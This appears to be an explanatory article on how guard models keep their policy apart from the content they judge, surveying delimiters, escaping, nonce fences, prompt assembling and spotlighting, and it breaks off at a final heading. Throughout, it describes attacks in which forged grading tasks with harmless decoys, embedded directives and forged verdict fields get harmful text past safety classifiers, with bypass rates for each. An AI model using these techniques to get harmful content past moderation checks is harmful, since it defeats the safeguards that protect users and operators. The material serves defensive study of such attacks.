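# Separating policy from content in the input of guard models

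## What a guard model reads and what it means to separate policy from content

A guard model is a language model that classifies content as violating or not violating a policy. Developers use guards to screen what users type to chat assistants and what the assistants answer. They also use them inside agents, where text also arrives from web pages and tools. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a guard's only job as reading a piece of content and deciding whether it is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks.

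The policy is the trusted text that defines what counts as a violation and how the guard should answer. Older moderation classifiers did not take this text as input. Their developers labelled thousands of examples under a fixed set of rules and trained the classifier to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the rules themselves, so it must be retrained whenever they change. When a guard takes its policy as text, the operator (the developer or platform that deploys the guard and writes its policy) can change the rules without retraining it. But the policy and the content being judged then enter the model through the same input, and some of the people who write the content would benefit from making the two hard to tell apart.

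*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard model built at Meta. Its prompt contains numbered categories of violation, a statement of whose messages to judge, the conversation, and the output format. For some training examples, the researchers deleted every violated category from the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe". The same conversation can therefore be unsafe under one policy and safe under another, so the guard has to judge it by the categories in the prompt.

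### One post, from policy to verdict

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria that separate violating content from permitted content, and short examples of borderline cases. For example, a gaming forum's spam policy might define spam as unsolicited or deceptive promotion, list repeated advertising and phishing as violations, list ordinary questions as permitted, and instruct the model to answer only 1 for a violation or 0 otherwise.

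A member then writes: "Does anyone know how to turn off motion blur? It makes me dizzy on the ice level." The forum's software inserts this post into the content slot, the part of the guard's prompt that the operator has reserved for untrusted text. With gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard that OpenAI built for operator-written policies, the software sends the policy in a system message and the post in a user message. "System" and "user" are message roles, the labels that a chat format attaches to each block of text. *CourtGuard* (2026), a study of how guards adapt to new policies, instead put the same guard's policy in a developer message. Other guards use no separate role for the policy, and plain text such as headings or begin-and-end lines marks where the policy stops and the content starts.

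The model receives the two messages as a single sequence of numbers. A chat template, a fixed set of rules for laying out a conversation, joins them into one string and puts markers around each message. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation) and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. In the harmony format, which OpenAI designed for its gpt-oss models, the text "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight numbers: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. The markers have numbers too. Number 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the header that names the role from the text, and 200007 closes the message. These markers are reserved tokens, vocabulary entries that developers set aside to mark structure.

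The guard's input is a single row of integers: several hundred for the policy, a couple of dozen for the complaint about motion blur, and a few markers between them. From this row the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A reasoning guard writes an analysis first and then its verdict. Here the verdict is 0, so the forum's software publishes the post. Llama Guard answers immediately with "safe" or "unsafe", each of which is a single token. The operator can use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a score and flag everything above a chosen threshold.

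The numbers that encode the post don't record who wrote it. The model distinguishes "motion blur" as content from "deceptive promotion" as policy by their positions in the sequence, specifically by which marker or label each one follows. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) contrast this with conventional computing, where a processor can mark a region of memory as not executable and will then run nothing stored there. They tested nine language models and found no comparable mechanism in any.

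### What the attacker controls

In December 2023, Inan and colleagues listed among Llama Guard's limitations that, as a language model, it "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks", in which text in the input takes over the model's task. They did not describe what such an attack on a guard would look like. Kanwat (2026) describes one in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, measures it on several guards and states a threat model.

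In that threat model, the attacker controls only the content, which might be a forum post, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or an earlier turn of a conversation. The attacker can't change the guard's weights, the policy, the rest of the prompt, the sampling settings or the threshold. The attacker wants harmful text to get past the guard whole and readable, so that the person or model receiving it can use it. Kanwat therefore leaves out attacks that paraphrase or disguise the harmful part. Such attacks can fool any classifier, including one with no policy in its input.

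Attackers also differ in how much they know. Kanwat's basic attackers see no scores, and some must guess the policy. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it, and in Kanwat's strongest setting also has the defended guard's weights. Operators can't count on the prompt format staying secret. Vendors publish the full prompt templates of several guards, which Artificial Analysis has printed, and most forums publish their rules.

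### Persuading the guard, or changing what it grades

An embedded instruction is text inside the content that tells the guard what to do or what verdict to give. For example, a spammer might add a request to approve the advert. If this works, it works by persuasion, as the guard considers the right text but obeys it instead of judging it.

Forged structure imitates the guard's own prompt format. The content contains both the violating text and what looks like another complete grading task for a harmless text (the decoy). The guard may then grade the decoy instead of the violating text and return "safe". This verdict is correct for the decoy, and the guard can reach it without obeying any order or changing its standards.

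Kanwat separated the two experimentally on Shieldstral, a small guard from Mistral AI that marks its fields with plain-text labels. The test used 75 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and Shieldstral flagged all of them when they stood alone. It still flagged all 75 when Kanwat added a directive to disregard the text above, but it judged all 75 safe when Kanwat instead added a forged grading task with a harmless decoy. Putting the directive before the forged task lowered the share judged safe to 92%, although it should have made a guard open to persuasion easier to fool. In a follow-up on 39 requests, Kanwat kept the forgery constant and changed only the decoy. Shieldstral judged every request safe with a harmless decoy, 33% with a borderline one, and none with a decoy that it would itself flag. Obedience cannot easily explain that pattern, since the decoy's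 content should not affect whether a guard obeys.

The distinction is less clear on other guards. On ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, instructions without a full forged task cleared up to 20% of the flagged items, and one forgery worked about as well with a harmful decoy (84.3%) as with a harmless one (83.3%). The guard was evidently not grading the decoy there, and the forgery's effect was closer to general disruption. On Llama Guard 3, just adding harmless text after the request, with no forgery, cleared 41.2% of the flagged items. The evidence for what happens inside the model is also thin. Kanwat looked for the mechanism in Shieldstral's internal activations and did not find it. It seems safest to treat persuasion and forged structure as two routes to the same wrong verdict, and to expect some attacks to use both.

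The difference matters because the usual precaution covers only one of the routes. In its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, Artificial Analysis tells the model to classify the user's message and never follow instructions inside it. This gives the guard a reason to resist persuasion, but a forged task may contain no instructions to resist. When Kanwat added an anti-injection directive to Shieldstral's policy, the attack succeeded as often as before.

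### Why a guard cannot ignore what it reads

OpenAI wants an assistant to ignore malicious instructions returned by a tool. For example, an assistant that summarizes email can do its job without following any commands in the email.

A guard that did the same would sometimes miss violations, because the instruction itself may be the violation. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a set of specialized classifiers for agents, one of which examines text that tools return. This classifier is prompted to decide whether the text functions as a live instruction to the assistant, for example by redirecting it into an unauthorized side task, or is ordinary source material, quoted text or part of an interface. To decide, the guard has to work out whom the instruction addresses and what would happen if the assistant obeyed it, without obeying the instruction itself.

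The two kinds of system also fail differently. A hijacked assistant takes an action that nobody asked for, such as sending an email, while a hijacked guard returns "safe" where it should have returned "unsafe". The application then passes the harmful text on, and in an agent the action that the text describes may run without further review. The wrong verdict looks like a correct one unless the guard writes out its reasoning and somebody reads it. This false "safe" verdict is the failure that matters most here. An attacker could also try to get harmless content blocked, but Kanwat treats that as denial of service and leaves it out.

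### A formal definition of separation

Zverev and colleagues offer a precise account of what separation would mean for language models in general. They treat a model *g* as a function of two arguments, an instruction argument and a data argument, that returns a probability distribution over output texts. Take a task prompt *s*, some data *d*, and a probe *x*, which is a short string that reads like a task of its own. The separation score is

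sep(*g*) = E [ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here + joins two strings, D measures how far apart two distributions are (Kullback–Leibler divergence, for instance), and E is the average over many triples of *s*, *d* and *x*. The score measures how much the model's output changes when the probe moves from the data to the instructions. A model that simply concatenates its two arguments scores zero, because its output is the same in both cases. A model that never treats data as instructions should produce very different outputs, because it carries out the probe when it appears among the instructions and only processes it when it appears among the data.

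Nobody can compute this directly because the set of possible outputs is too large, so Zverev and colleagues check the output for tell-tale words instead. In one item, the task is to rate the sentiment of a passage, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The empirical score is the share of items where the tell-tale word is absent when the probe is in the data, counting only items where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions.

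The nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on a set of 9,160 items, with the system message standing in for the instruction argument and the user message for the data argument. More capable models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a guard. Zverev and colleagues also concede that the stand-in is imperfect, because developers train chat models to respond to what users ask.

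The definition fits a classifier badly in at least three ways. First, it ignores whether the output is correct, as Zverev and colleagues say, and a bigger difference between the two runs is not always better for a guard. Moving the sentence "advertising is allowed here" from a post into the policy should flip the verdict on an advert, but moving the question about crows should not change the verdict. Second, a guard that can only answer 0 or 1 never writes "murder", wherever the probe sits, so calculating the empirical score would mean dividing by zero. Third, the probes are all embedded instructions, and a guard could ignore every one of them and still grade a forged decoy.

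### Three questions about a boundary

"Separation" is used loosely for several different achievements, and a defense can manage one of them while failing at the next.

1. Can content forge the boundary? This is a question about software, and an engineer can often settle it without running the model. If the labels are plain text, anybody can type them. If they are reserved tokens, the answer depends on whether the operator's tokenizer turns a typed imitation into the real reserved number.
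2. Can the model tell on which side of the boundary a token lies? Even an unforgeable marker is only one more number in the row. Whatever the model computes for a word deep inside a long post has to carry some trace that the word is content.
3. Does the model act on it? The guard has to use the policy as the rule and the content as the thing under judgment, and a model might register the difference without its verdict depending on it.

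An example from Zverev and colleagues shows why the first question is not enough. They set up an email client on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, put tags around the emails, and told the model never to answer requests found in them. One email, a friendly note about a team-building event, asked for a confirmation, and the model issued the command to send one. The tags were intact and nothing had been forged, yet the separation failed. We cannot tell from the output alone whether it failed at the second question or the third. The same is true of most figures on guards, which count verdicts and so bear most directly on the third question.

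### How researchers score a guard

Recall is the share of violating items that the guard flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A guard that flags everything has perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 100%. If a guard gives each item a score, lowering the threshold for flagging can raise recall but can also raise the false-positive rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen violating item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

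Over-refusal means flagging harmless content, and researchers usually measure it on items likely to provoke it. XSTest, for instance, contains 250 safe prompts with words that often occur in unsafe requests. The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of items. In Kanwat's tests, Shieldstral flagged 5.9% of an ordinary sample of harmless items but 51.5% of the harmless items in the OR-Bench-hard benchmark.

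Attack success rate, used for assistants and agents, is the share of attempts in which the system follows the injected instruction. The corresponding measure for guards is bypass rate, which is the share of the items a guard flags without an attack that it clears under attack. An invented example shows the effect of counting only flagged items. Two guards each see 100 violating posts, first alone and then with an attack added. If a guard misses a post at first, we assume it also misses that post under attack.

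| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the guard flags with no attack | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged posts it clears under attack | 30 | 2 |
| Bypass rate | 30/60 = 50% | 2/20 = 10% |
| Share of all 100 posts it clears under attack | 70% | 82% |

The attack removes half of guard A's detections but changes only two of guard B's verdicts. Guard B looks like the easier target in the last row because it is a poor classifier, worse than guard A even without the attack. Counting all the posts would attribute to the attack 40 misses on guard A, and 80 on guard B, that happened without it.

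Because of this restriction, a bypass rate does not measure what the guard missed before the attack. ShieldGemma flagged only 168 of the 600 harmful items in Kanwat's benchmark, so the 100% bypass rate of the strongest attack on it applies to 28% of them. The rate also depends on the choice of items, threshold and attack. Kanwat reports four headline bypass rates for the undefended Shieldstral, ranging from 70.9% to 100%.

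Bypass rates and attack success rates cannot be converted into each other. Much of the research on separation studies assistants and agents and reports attack success rates, which measure how often a model follows injected instructions. An assistant can lower this rate by ignoring the injected text, but a guard that ignored the same text might return "safe" on an item whose only violation was the injected instruction.

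## Delimiters, escaping and random boundary strings

The easiest way to separate policy from content is to change the text around the content slot. This takes a few lines of code in the software that builds the prompt, and the operator needs no access to the model's weights or tokenizer.

Fixed tags are constant strings before and after the content, such as lines marking the start and end of a forum post. Typed fields give the policy and the content separate named slots in a structured format such as JSON. A standard JSON library escapes the content as it inserts it, adding a backslash before each quotation mark so that the content can't close its own field and open another. Operators who use plain-text labels can escape the characters that make up the labels by hand, or strip label-like strings from the content.

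The policy can include a warning to ignore instructions in the content. Repeating the task after the content ends the prompt with the operator's question rather than the attacker's text. A nonce fence is a pair of delimiters containing a new random string that the software generates for each request. The policy states the string, which does not exist until after the attacker has written the content.

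The table compares these measures on the three questions about a boundary. The last two columns give each measure's purpose, which may differ from its effect.

| Measure | Can content forge the boundary? | Meant to help the model tell the sides apart? | Meant to make the model act on the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tags | Yes, by typing them | Yes | No |
| Typed fields | Not in software, if a library escapes the content | Yes | No |
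| Escaping or stripping | Only with strings the filter misses | No | No |
| Warning in the policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Task repeated after the content | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nonce fence | Only by guessing the random string | Yes | No |

### The arithmetic of a nonce fence

Suppose the forum's software draws four random hexadecimal digits for every post. There are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible strings, so a single guess succeeds with probability 1/65,536. Because the software redraws the digits each time, a failed guess tells the attacker nothing about the next string, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 guesses succeeds is

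1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^1,000 ≈ 1.5%

Someone who automates posting can make the roughly 45,000 guesses needed for an even chance of success. With 128 random bits, or 32 hexadecimal digits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings, so the probability that any of a billion guesses succeeds is roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

Redrawing the boundary string matters as well as its length. If the software kept the same four hexadecimal digits, an attacker who never repeated a guess would find them within 65,536 attempts. A fixed string of any length also becomes permanently ineffective once it leaks through a log or a reply.

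This calculation covers only forging the exact string. A conventional parser treats everything before the closing string as data, but a language model may not. It may still treat a new heading inside the fence as the start of a new task. Escaped JSON has the same problem, since the guard doesn't run a JSON parser on its prompt.

### Polymorphic Prompt Assembling

Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA) is a defense for assistants and agents that varies the separators and the layout of the prompt. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the software picks a pair of separators at random from a prepared list for each request. It also picks one of several wordings for the system prompt, writes the separators into it, and wraps the user's text in the same separators.

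Their analysis includes the possibility that a fence fails even though nobody has guessed it. If the attacker knows all *n* separators on the list but not which one the software chose, the probability of a breach is

P = 1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *p*

where *p* is the average probability that an attack succeeds despite a wrong guess. To make *p* small, Wang and colleagues tested 100 separators against variants of 20 strong attacks, kept the 20 best, and had a language model generate mutations of them. This produced 84 separators with an average *p* of at most 5%. Putting *n* = 84 and *p* = 5% into the formula gives 1.2% for correct guesses plus 4.9% for wrong ones, about 6.1% in total. A longer list shrinks only the 1.2%. A nonce fence is the limiting case, in which *n* is so large that P equals *p*.

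Wang and colleagues then attacked an agent that summarized text. They used 1,200 attacks from 12 categories and tried each one five times. The attack success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. Some categories had higher rates, such as role-playing attacks, which succeeded 33.4% of the time on the Llama model. Assembling the prompt took 0.06 milliseconds per request.

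With GPT-3.5 and the same list of separators, five wordings of the system prompt gave attack success rates from 21% to 95%, even though the separators were equally hard to guess each time. The best wording specified where the user's input was, told the model to ignore instructions there, and restated the task in capitals. The worst only briefly declared a valid input zone. Even the best wording's 21% is far above GPT-3.5's 1.8% attack success rate in the main test, presumably because the two tests used different attacks.

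Wang and colleagues took the attacks in their main test from earlier research and left adaptive attacks to future work. Dorzhiev and Liu's *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) suggests that the low averages depended on this choice of attacks. They ran PPA on the same Llama model, and a newer attack, an obfuscated injection with an urgent tone, succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts. One payload-splitting attack, which breaks an instruction into pieces, succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured a 1.6% success rate for that whole category.

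To fix this, Dorzhiev and Liu replaced the prepared list with what is effectively a nonce fence. Their software hashes a timestamp, a session identifier and 128 random bits, and uses 96 bits of the result in each separator. The success rate fell from 88% to 38% for the newer attack and from 87% to 13% for payload splitting. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newer attack's success rate fell only from 45% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

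The unpredictability of the new strings can explain little of the improvement on Llama. The attacks were fixed templates, and no separator from the old list appeared more than eight times in the 100 runs. A template containing one of those separators could therefore have matched the one in use at most eight times, yet there were 50 fewer successes with the new strings. Something else about the new strings, such as their form or their uniform labels, probably caused most of the improvement. The remaining 38% success rate directly measures *p* for this attack, because the chance of anyone guessing the new strings was negligible.

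Fresh strings limit the damage from leaks. One attack that imitated boundary markers got the model to reveal its separators in 47% of runs with the old list and in none with fresh strings. Simply asking the model to repeat the boundary worked every time in both versions, but a fresh string is useless to an attacker after the request it belongs to. A guard that answers only 0 or 1 has little opportunity to leak anything. A reasoning guard could leak its boundary string if the operator shows the guard's analysis to users.

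### Reminders and the order of the prompt

Most of these ideas predate PPA. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie et al., 2023) introduced BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and code. All 25 models tested were vulnerable to some degree, and GPT-4 had the highest attack success rate, at 31.0%.

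They attributed this to two weaknesses: models can't tell information from instructions, and they don't know that they should leave instructions in outside content alone. Their defenses used only prompting and had a part for each weakness. An "explicit reminder" told the model not to execute instructions in the content. "Boundary awareness" showed the model where the content was, either through worked examples or by moving the content into an earlier turn and giving the task in the latest one. With the reminder included, these methods moderately reduced GPT-4's rate, to 20.6% with the earlier turn and 24.1% with the examples. On Vicuna-13B, a small open model, the examples slightly raised the rate, from 15.3% to 16.6%. Three years later, *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) still lists both BIPIA's defenses and PPA among the existing protections for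 agents.

BIPIA also provides indirect evidence on repeating the task after the content. Its question-answering prompts ended with the user's question, while its summarization prompts ended with the untrusted article. GPT-4 followed injected instructions in 39.2% of summarization cases and in 15.2% to 34.7% of cases involving questions about emails, web pages and tables. As a defense, Yi and colleagues moved the content to an earlier turn, so the summarization prompt now ended with an instruction, and the rate for summarization fell to 18.1%. The rates for web pages and tables, whose prompts already ended with a question, fell by only two and five percentage points. This is consistent with models giving extra weight to the last instruction, but the tasks differ in other ways and the defense changed several things at once.

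Guards have the additional problem that repeating "does the document violate the policy?" after the content is ambiguous if the content contains a forged task with a harmless decoy. The question could refer to either document, and the decoy is nearer. Qwen3Guard's template ends with instructions after the conversation. In a small probe on 40 flagged items, Kanwat got 5 cleared by forging only a new conversation, and all 40 by forging the whole task, including those closing instructions. The text after the content may have made this attack more laborious, but it did not prevent it.

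### The Shieldstral test

Kanwat's experiments on Shieldstral provide the most direct evidence about text-level measures on a guard model. Shieldstral's fixed system message tells it to judge a document by a query and an instruction, and to answer only yes or no. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0* describes three fields in the user message: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a single yes/no question, and the document. The sample code in Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* joins these fields with plain-text labels and inserts the document unchanged, so an operator who copies it gets fixed delimiters and no escaping.

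Kanwat wrote down predictions before trying text-level fixes on the same 75 AdvBench requests. With no fix, the forged task gets all 75 past the guard. The warning in the policy made no difference, as predicted. Kanwat also predicted that escaping would solve the problem, but escaping the brackets in the content still left a bypass rate of 88% (66 requests). Stripping labels left 91% (68), and a nonce fence left 93% (70). These differences are too small to say which fix is best.

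Escaping and stripping probably failed because they missed some of the forged labels. Kanwat found that forged labels worked in any of seven styles, with bypass rates from 83% to 100%, while the same words without labels never worked. Removing every label should therefore have stopped the attack, but the bypass rate with the filter was 91%. A filter needs a clear definition of what to remove, and there is none for the strings that look like labels to a language model.

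In a second experiment, Kanwat left the content unchanged and built a detector that flagged anything containing a label-like string from a fixed English list. The detector stopped every attack from the forgery families reserved for training the guard. On families held out from that training, 23.2% of attacks got through, all of them with labels in Spanish or Chinese. A longer list would catch those, but the detector was already flagging too much. Together, the detector and the guard flagged 58.6% of a set of harmless structured texts, such as FAQs, forms and chat logs, compared with 5.8% for the guard alone.

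Attackers got past the nonce fence without guessing the nonce. The forged task sat inside the fence, and Shieldstral usually graded it anyway. The wrong-guess term in the PPA formula covers this case and accounts for almost the whole bypass rate here. Keeping the policy secret was no more useful. In exploratory tests, a forged task with a generic safety question cleared 89% of the requests, and stacking five guesses, none of them the operator's actual question, cleared all of them.

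A second guard, Llama Guard 3, provides a partial test of delimiters because its prompt surrounds the conversation with fixed begin and end lines. In every label style and language that Kanwat tried, a single forged task with a harmless decoy made the guard pass between 84% and 100% of the items it had flagged. The fixed lines evidently did not stop the forgery, although part of the effect comes from Llama Guard 3's sensitivity to any trailing text.

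The test of escaping, stripping and fencing comes from one preprint by an independent researcher, and it covered only one guard, of about three billion parameters, and short English documents. The PPA results suggest that a fence's success can depend heavily on the sentence that introduces it, so the fence might have done better than 93% with a different introduction. A larger guard might also follow such a sentence more reliably. Kanwat reported the attack to the vendors of all five guards in the benchmark in October 2026, and none had replied when the preprint appeared. The code and data are public, so other researchers can rerun the test and vary the wording.

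### Typed fields on other judges

Shieldstral's labels are plain text, which leaves open whether a real structured interface would do better. JEV, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI, has such an interface. The developer defines questions in advance, and the content arrives in a separate field as a string or a JSON object. JEV generates no text and returns a probability for each possible answer. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares bypass rates for JEV, five general-purpose language models acting as judges, and purpose-built classifiers including Llama Guard 3. The general-purpose models received the same content between fixed tags.

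They added forged fields to the JSON object, such as a false record that an earlier check had approved the content. On requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, none of the eight forgeries cleared anything that JEV had flagged. Two of them made JEV more likely to flag content. The five that forged the object's structure cleared up to 9% on GPT-6 Astra, which is barely above noise, since GPT-6 Astra changed 7.5% of its verdicts when given identical input again.

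On phishing emails, by contrast, JEV flagged 62 of 100, and a forged approval cleared 19% of those. A forged verdict from an upstream moderation service cleared 24%, and the two together cleared 29% (95% interval 18% to 40%). The combined forgery cleared 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% to 11% for three GLM models. Fields that stated a verdict about the email were effective, while those that only claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval, cleared 3% to 5%.

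JEV's interface was the same in both tests, and the attacker never reached the field that holds the developer's questions, but the tests required different kinds of judgment. Li and colleagues suggest that JEV does best when there is one clear cue to check, whereas a phishing verdict combines sender, links, urgency and tone. A forged "not spam" result can become one more piece of evidence. In this case, the content influenced the verdict through a false claim about itself, even though the software kept it separate from the questions.

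Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to typed fields in general. First, the forgeries reached JEV as genuine fields of the object, as they would if an operator let outsiders write some of the fields. An operator who escapes the whole email into a single string would present a harder target. Second, as Kanwat points out, none of the forgeries introduced a new task to grade. On Shieldstral, forged verdicts cleared only 6% to 19% of flagged items, against 96% for a forged task. JEV's perfect record on harmful requests was therefore achieved only against the weaker kind of forgery. It also came with more false alarms, as JEV flagged 27% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the language-model judges.

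### Whether delimiters are still worth having

Supporters of delimiters can accept all of this and still want them, because they are an easily added layer of defense and training can build on them.

The first argument is reasonably well supported. Dorzhiev and Liu found that generating fresh separators added 2.7 microseconds per request, with no measured loss of quality on 100 ordinary tasks. On assistants, fences and reminders have prevented a meaningful share of attacks, and they may also stop an attacker who copies an old injection from the web. The measured benefit on a guard is much smaller. The best text-level fix on Shieldstral stopped 9 of 75 forgeries, so an operator who adds such a fix shouldn't relax the threshold or drop human review because of it.

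The choice of measure also matters more for a guard than for an assistant. A fence or an escaped JSON field leaves the content's wording available to the guard, but stripping deletes part of it, and the deleted part may be the best evidence of an attack. On a web development forum, stripping would also damage ordinary posts that quote code. If an operator wants only one text-level measure, a long nonce with a plainly worded instruction seems the better choice.

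The argument from training is harder to settle. BIPIA's strongest defense added two new tokens around the content and fine-tuned the model on attacked examples, which reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B from 12.4% to 0.5%. To measure how much "boundary awareness" contributed, Yi and colleagues removed both the tokens and the training, so their experiment can't show whether the boundary was necessary.

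Kanwat tested reserved tokens and training separately on Shieldstral. Without training, the bypass rate was 76.8% with reserved tokens, which cannot appear in content, and 75.0% with the original format. Training lowered the rate to around 1% with or without the reserved tokens, so the plain-text labels already in the prompt were enough of a boundary for training to work. The reserved tokens clearly helped only against an attacker who could use the guard's score to search for weaknesses. That attacker succeeded on 34 of 50 items with the tokens and 47 without them.

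## Marking or encoding the whole content

A fence marks only the edges of the content, so a word deep inside a long post may be hundreds of tokens from the nearest sign that an outsider wrote it. Shieldstral usually graded a forged task that sat inside an intact nonce fence, so marking the edges was evidently not enough for that guard.

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed marking untrusted text throughout to make its origin visible. The software transforms the text before inserting it into the prompt, and the system prompt describes the transformation and tells the model not to obey anything in the transformed text. The paper describes three versions, and the table shows what each does to a harmless forum post.

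| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<< How do I turn off motion blur? >>` |
| Datamarking | `How^do^I^turn^off^motion^blur?` |
| Encoding (base64) | `SG93IGRvIEkgdHVybiBvZmYgbW90aW9uIGJsdXI/` |

Delimiting adds a symbol at each end of the sentence and leaves the text between them unchanged. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, here a caret, so every word is next to a sign of where it came from.

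Encoding rewrites the whole content. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, and in plain English text each character is one byte. The letters H, o and w have the values 72, 111 and 119, which make 24 bits. Base64 splits these into four groups of six bits, with the values 18, 6, 61 and 55, and looks each value up in a 64-character alphabet to get S, G, 9 and 3. The post's 30 characters become 40. The model has no decoder, so it has to read the result using whatever it learned about base64 in training.

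### The 2024 experiments

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each containing an attack that told the model to forget its instructions and answer with a single keyword. They asked text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to summarize the documents or answer questions about them. An attack counted as successful only if it took over the answer completely, so a proper summary that mentioned the keyword in passing counted as a failed attack.

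With no defense, the attacks succeeded 50% to 60% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo. A warning in the prompt made almost no difference, and adding delimiters cut the success rate by about half. In summarization, datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 40% to zero on text-davinci-003. In question answering, the rate with datamarking was 8.0% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1.0% on GPT-4 and zero on text-davinci-003. Encoding had the lowest success rates on GPT-3.5-Turbo, at 0.0% in summarization and 1.8% in question answering.

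Hines and colleagues then tested whether the transformations hurt performance on ordinary tasks, using benchmarks for reading comprehension, yes/no questions, word meanings and the sentiment of film reviews. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on any of them. Encoding left GPT-4's scores unchanged on most benchmarks but badly lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's, because that model could not decode the text accurately. They therefore recommended datamarking as a minimum and encoding only for the most capable models. They advised against delimiting.

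The most often repeated figure is a fall from above 50% to below 2%. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding achieved this, but that model could not reliably read encoded text, so some of the improvement may have come from its failure to understand the instructions in the documents. The datamarking results don't have this problem, because the same model read marked text without difficulty. But all the attacks were variations on one simple request, and none was adapted to the defense.

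### When the attacker knows the marker

Hines and colleagues assume that the system prompt will leak. An attacker who knows a fixed delimiter can type it to make the content appear to end early. Datamarking replaces the spaces in the content with a marker, so an attacker can avoid the marks by writing without spaces.

Their remedy is to draw a new marker for every request and insert it at random points between tokens, even where there is no space. Even five characters from a set of 32 give about 33.6 million possible markers. As with a nonce fence, though, making the marker hard to guess doesn't ensure that the model treats the marked text as content.

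*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants tried to make an email assistant send a message nobody had asked for. One of the defenses was a randomized version of marking, which replaced the spaces in each email with a random short string and added delimiters with a random suffix. The organizers explained the method to participants but kept the exact delimiters secret. Across the whole contest, the top teams often imitated the chat format's markers to pass their text off as a new user message, which is the assistant's equivalent of forged structure.

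The choice of encoding matters too. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker who knows that the software applies ROT13 can apply it first, and the software will then restore the plain instructions. Hines and colleagues prefer base64, which they call a one-way transformation. The term is loose, since anyone can decode base64, but the output has no spaces and almost no punctuation, so it is hard to find input that encodes to a readable instruction.

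### Spotlighting since 2024

Hines and colleagues admitted that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, gives an explanation that has little to do with provenance. In Google's version, the software inserts a control token into untrusted text every eight characters. With a block standing for the token, the forum post would become:

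`How do I▮ turn of▮f motion▮ blur?`

Spotlighting can split a word such as "off" into two pieces. When the Gemini researchers varied the settings, they found that it worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, which made the model less likely to read the attack as an instruction. Summaries remained mostly as good as before. The researchers expect the method to fail in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a whole word and there is less to break. They also tested defended versions of Gemini 2.0 against attacks optimized on the undefended model. Spotlighting was one of three prompt-level defenses that were only marginally successful, while a warning placed after the untrusted text did much better.

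Microsoft still uses spotlighting as one of several layers of defense. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (July 2025) classes it as a probabilistic defense, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but guarantees nothing. A separate classifier, Prompt Shields, looks for injections that get through. Microsoft then limits the damage with deterministic measures, such as access controls, blocks on known ways of leaking data, and required user approval for certain actions. A guard model often has no further checks like these after it.

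Microsoft also offers spotlighting in Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. ESG's *AI Content Safety Controls for Azure AI Foundry* lists it among the announcements at the Build conference in 2025. According to the documentation, *Prompt Shields in Microsoft Foundry*, the feature is a preview, is off by default, and converts documents to base64 before the model reads them. Microsoft warns that this adds tokens and can push large documents over the input limit. Replies also occasionally mention the base64 encoding when nobody asked about it, which would be a nuisance in a chat but could break software that expects a guard to answer only 0 or 1. The sample output in the post announcing the public preview is instead a detector's list of suspicious passages with a risk level for each, so Microsoft seems to use the name for more than one function.

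*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks almost always defeat prompt-level defenses, including a version of spotlighting that used delimiters.

### What changes when the reader is a guard

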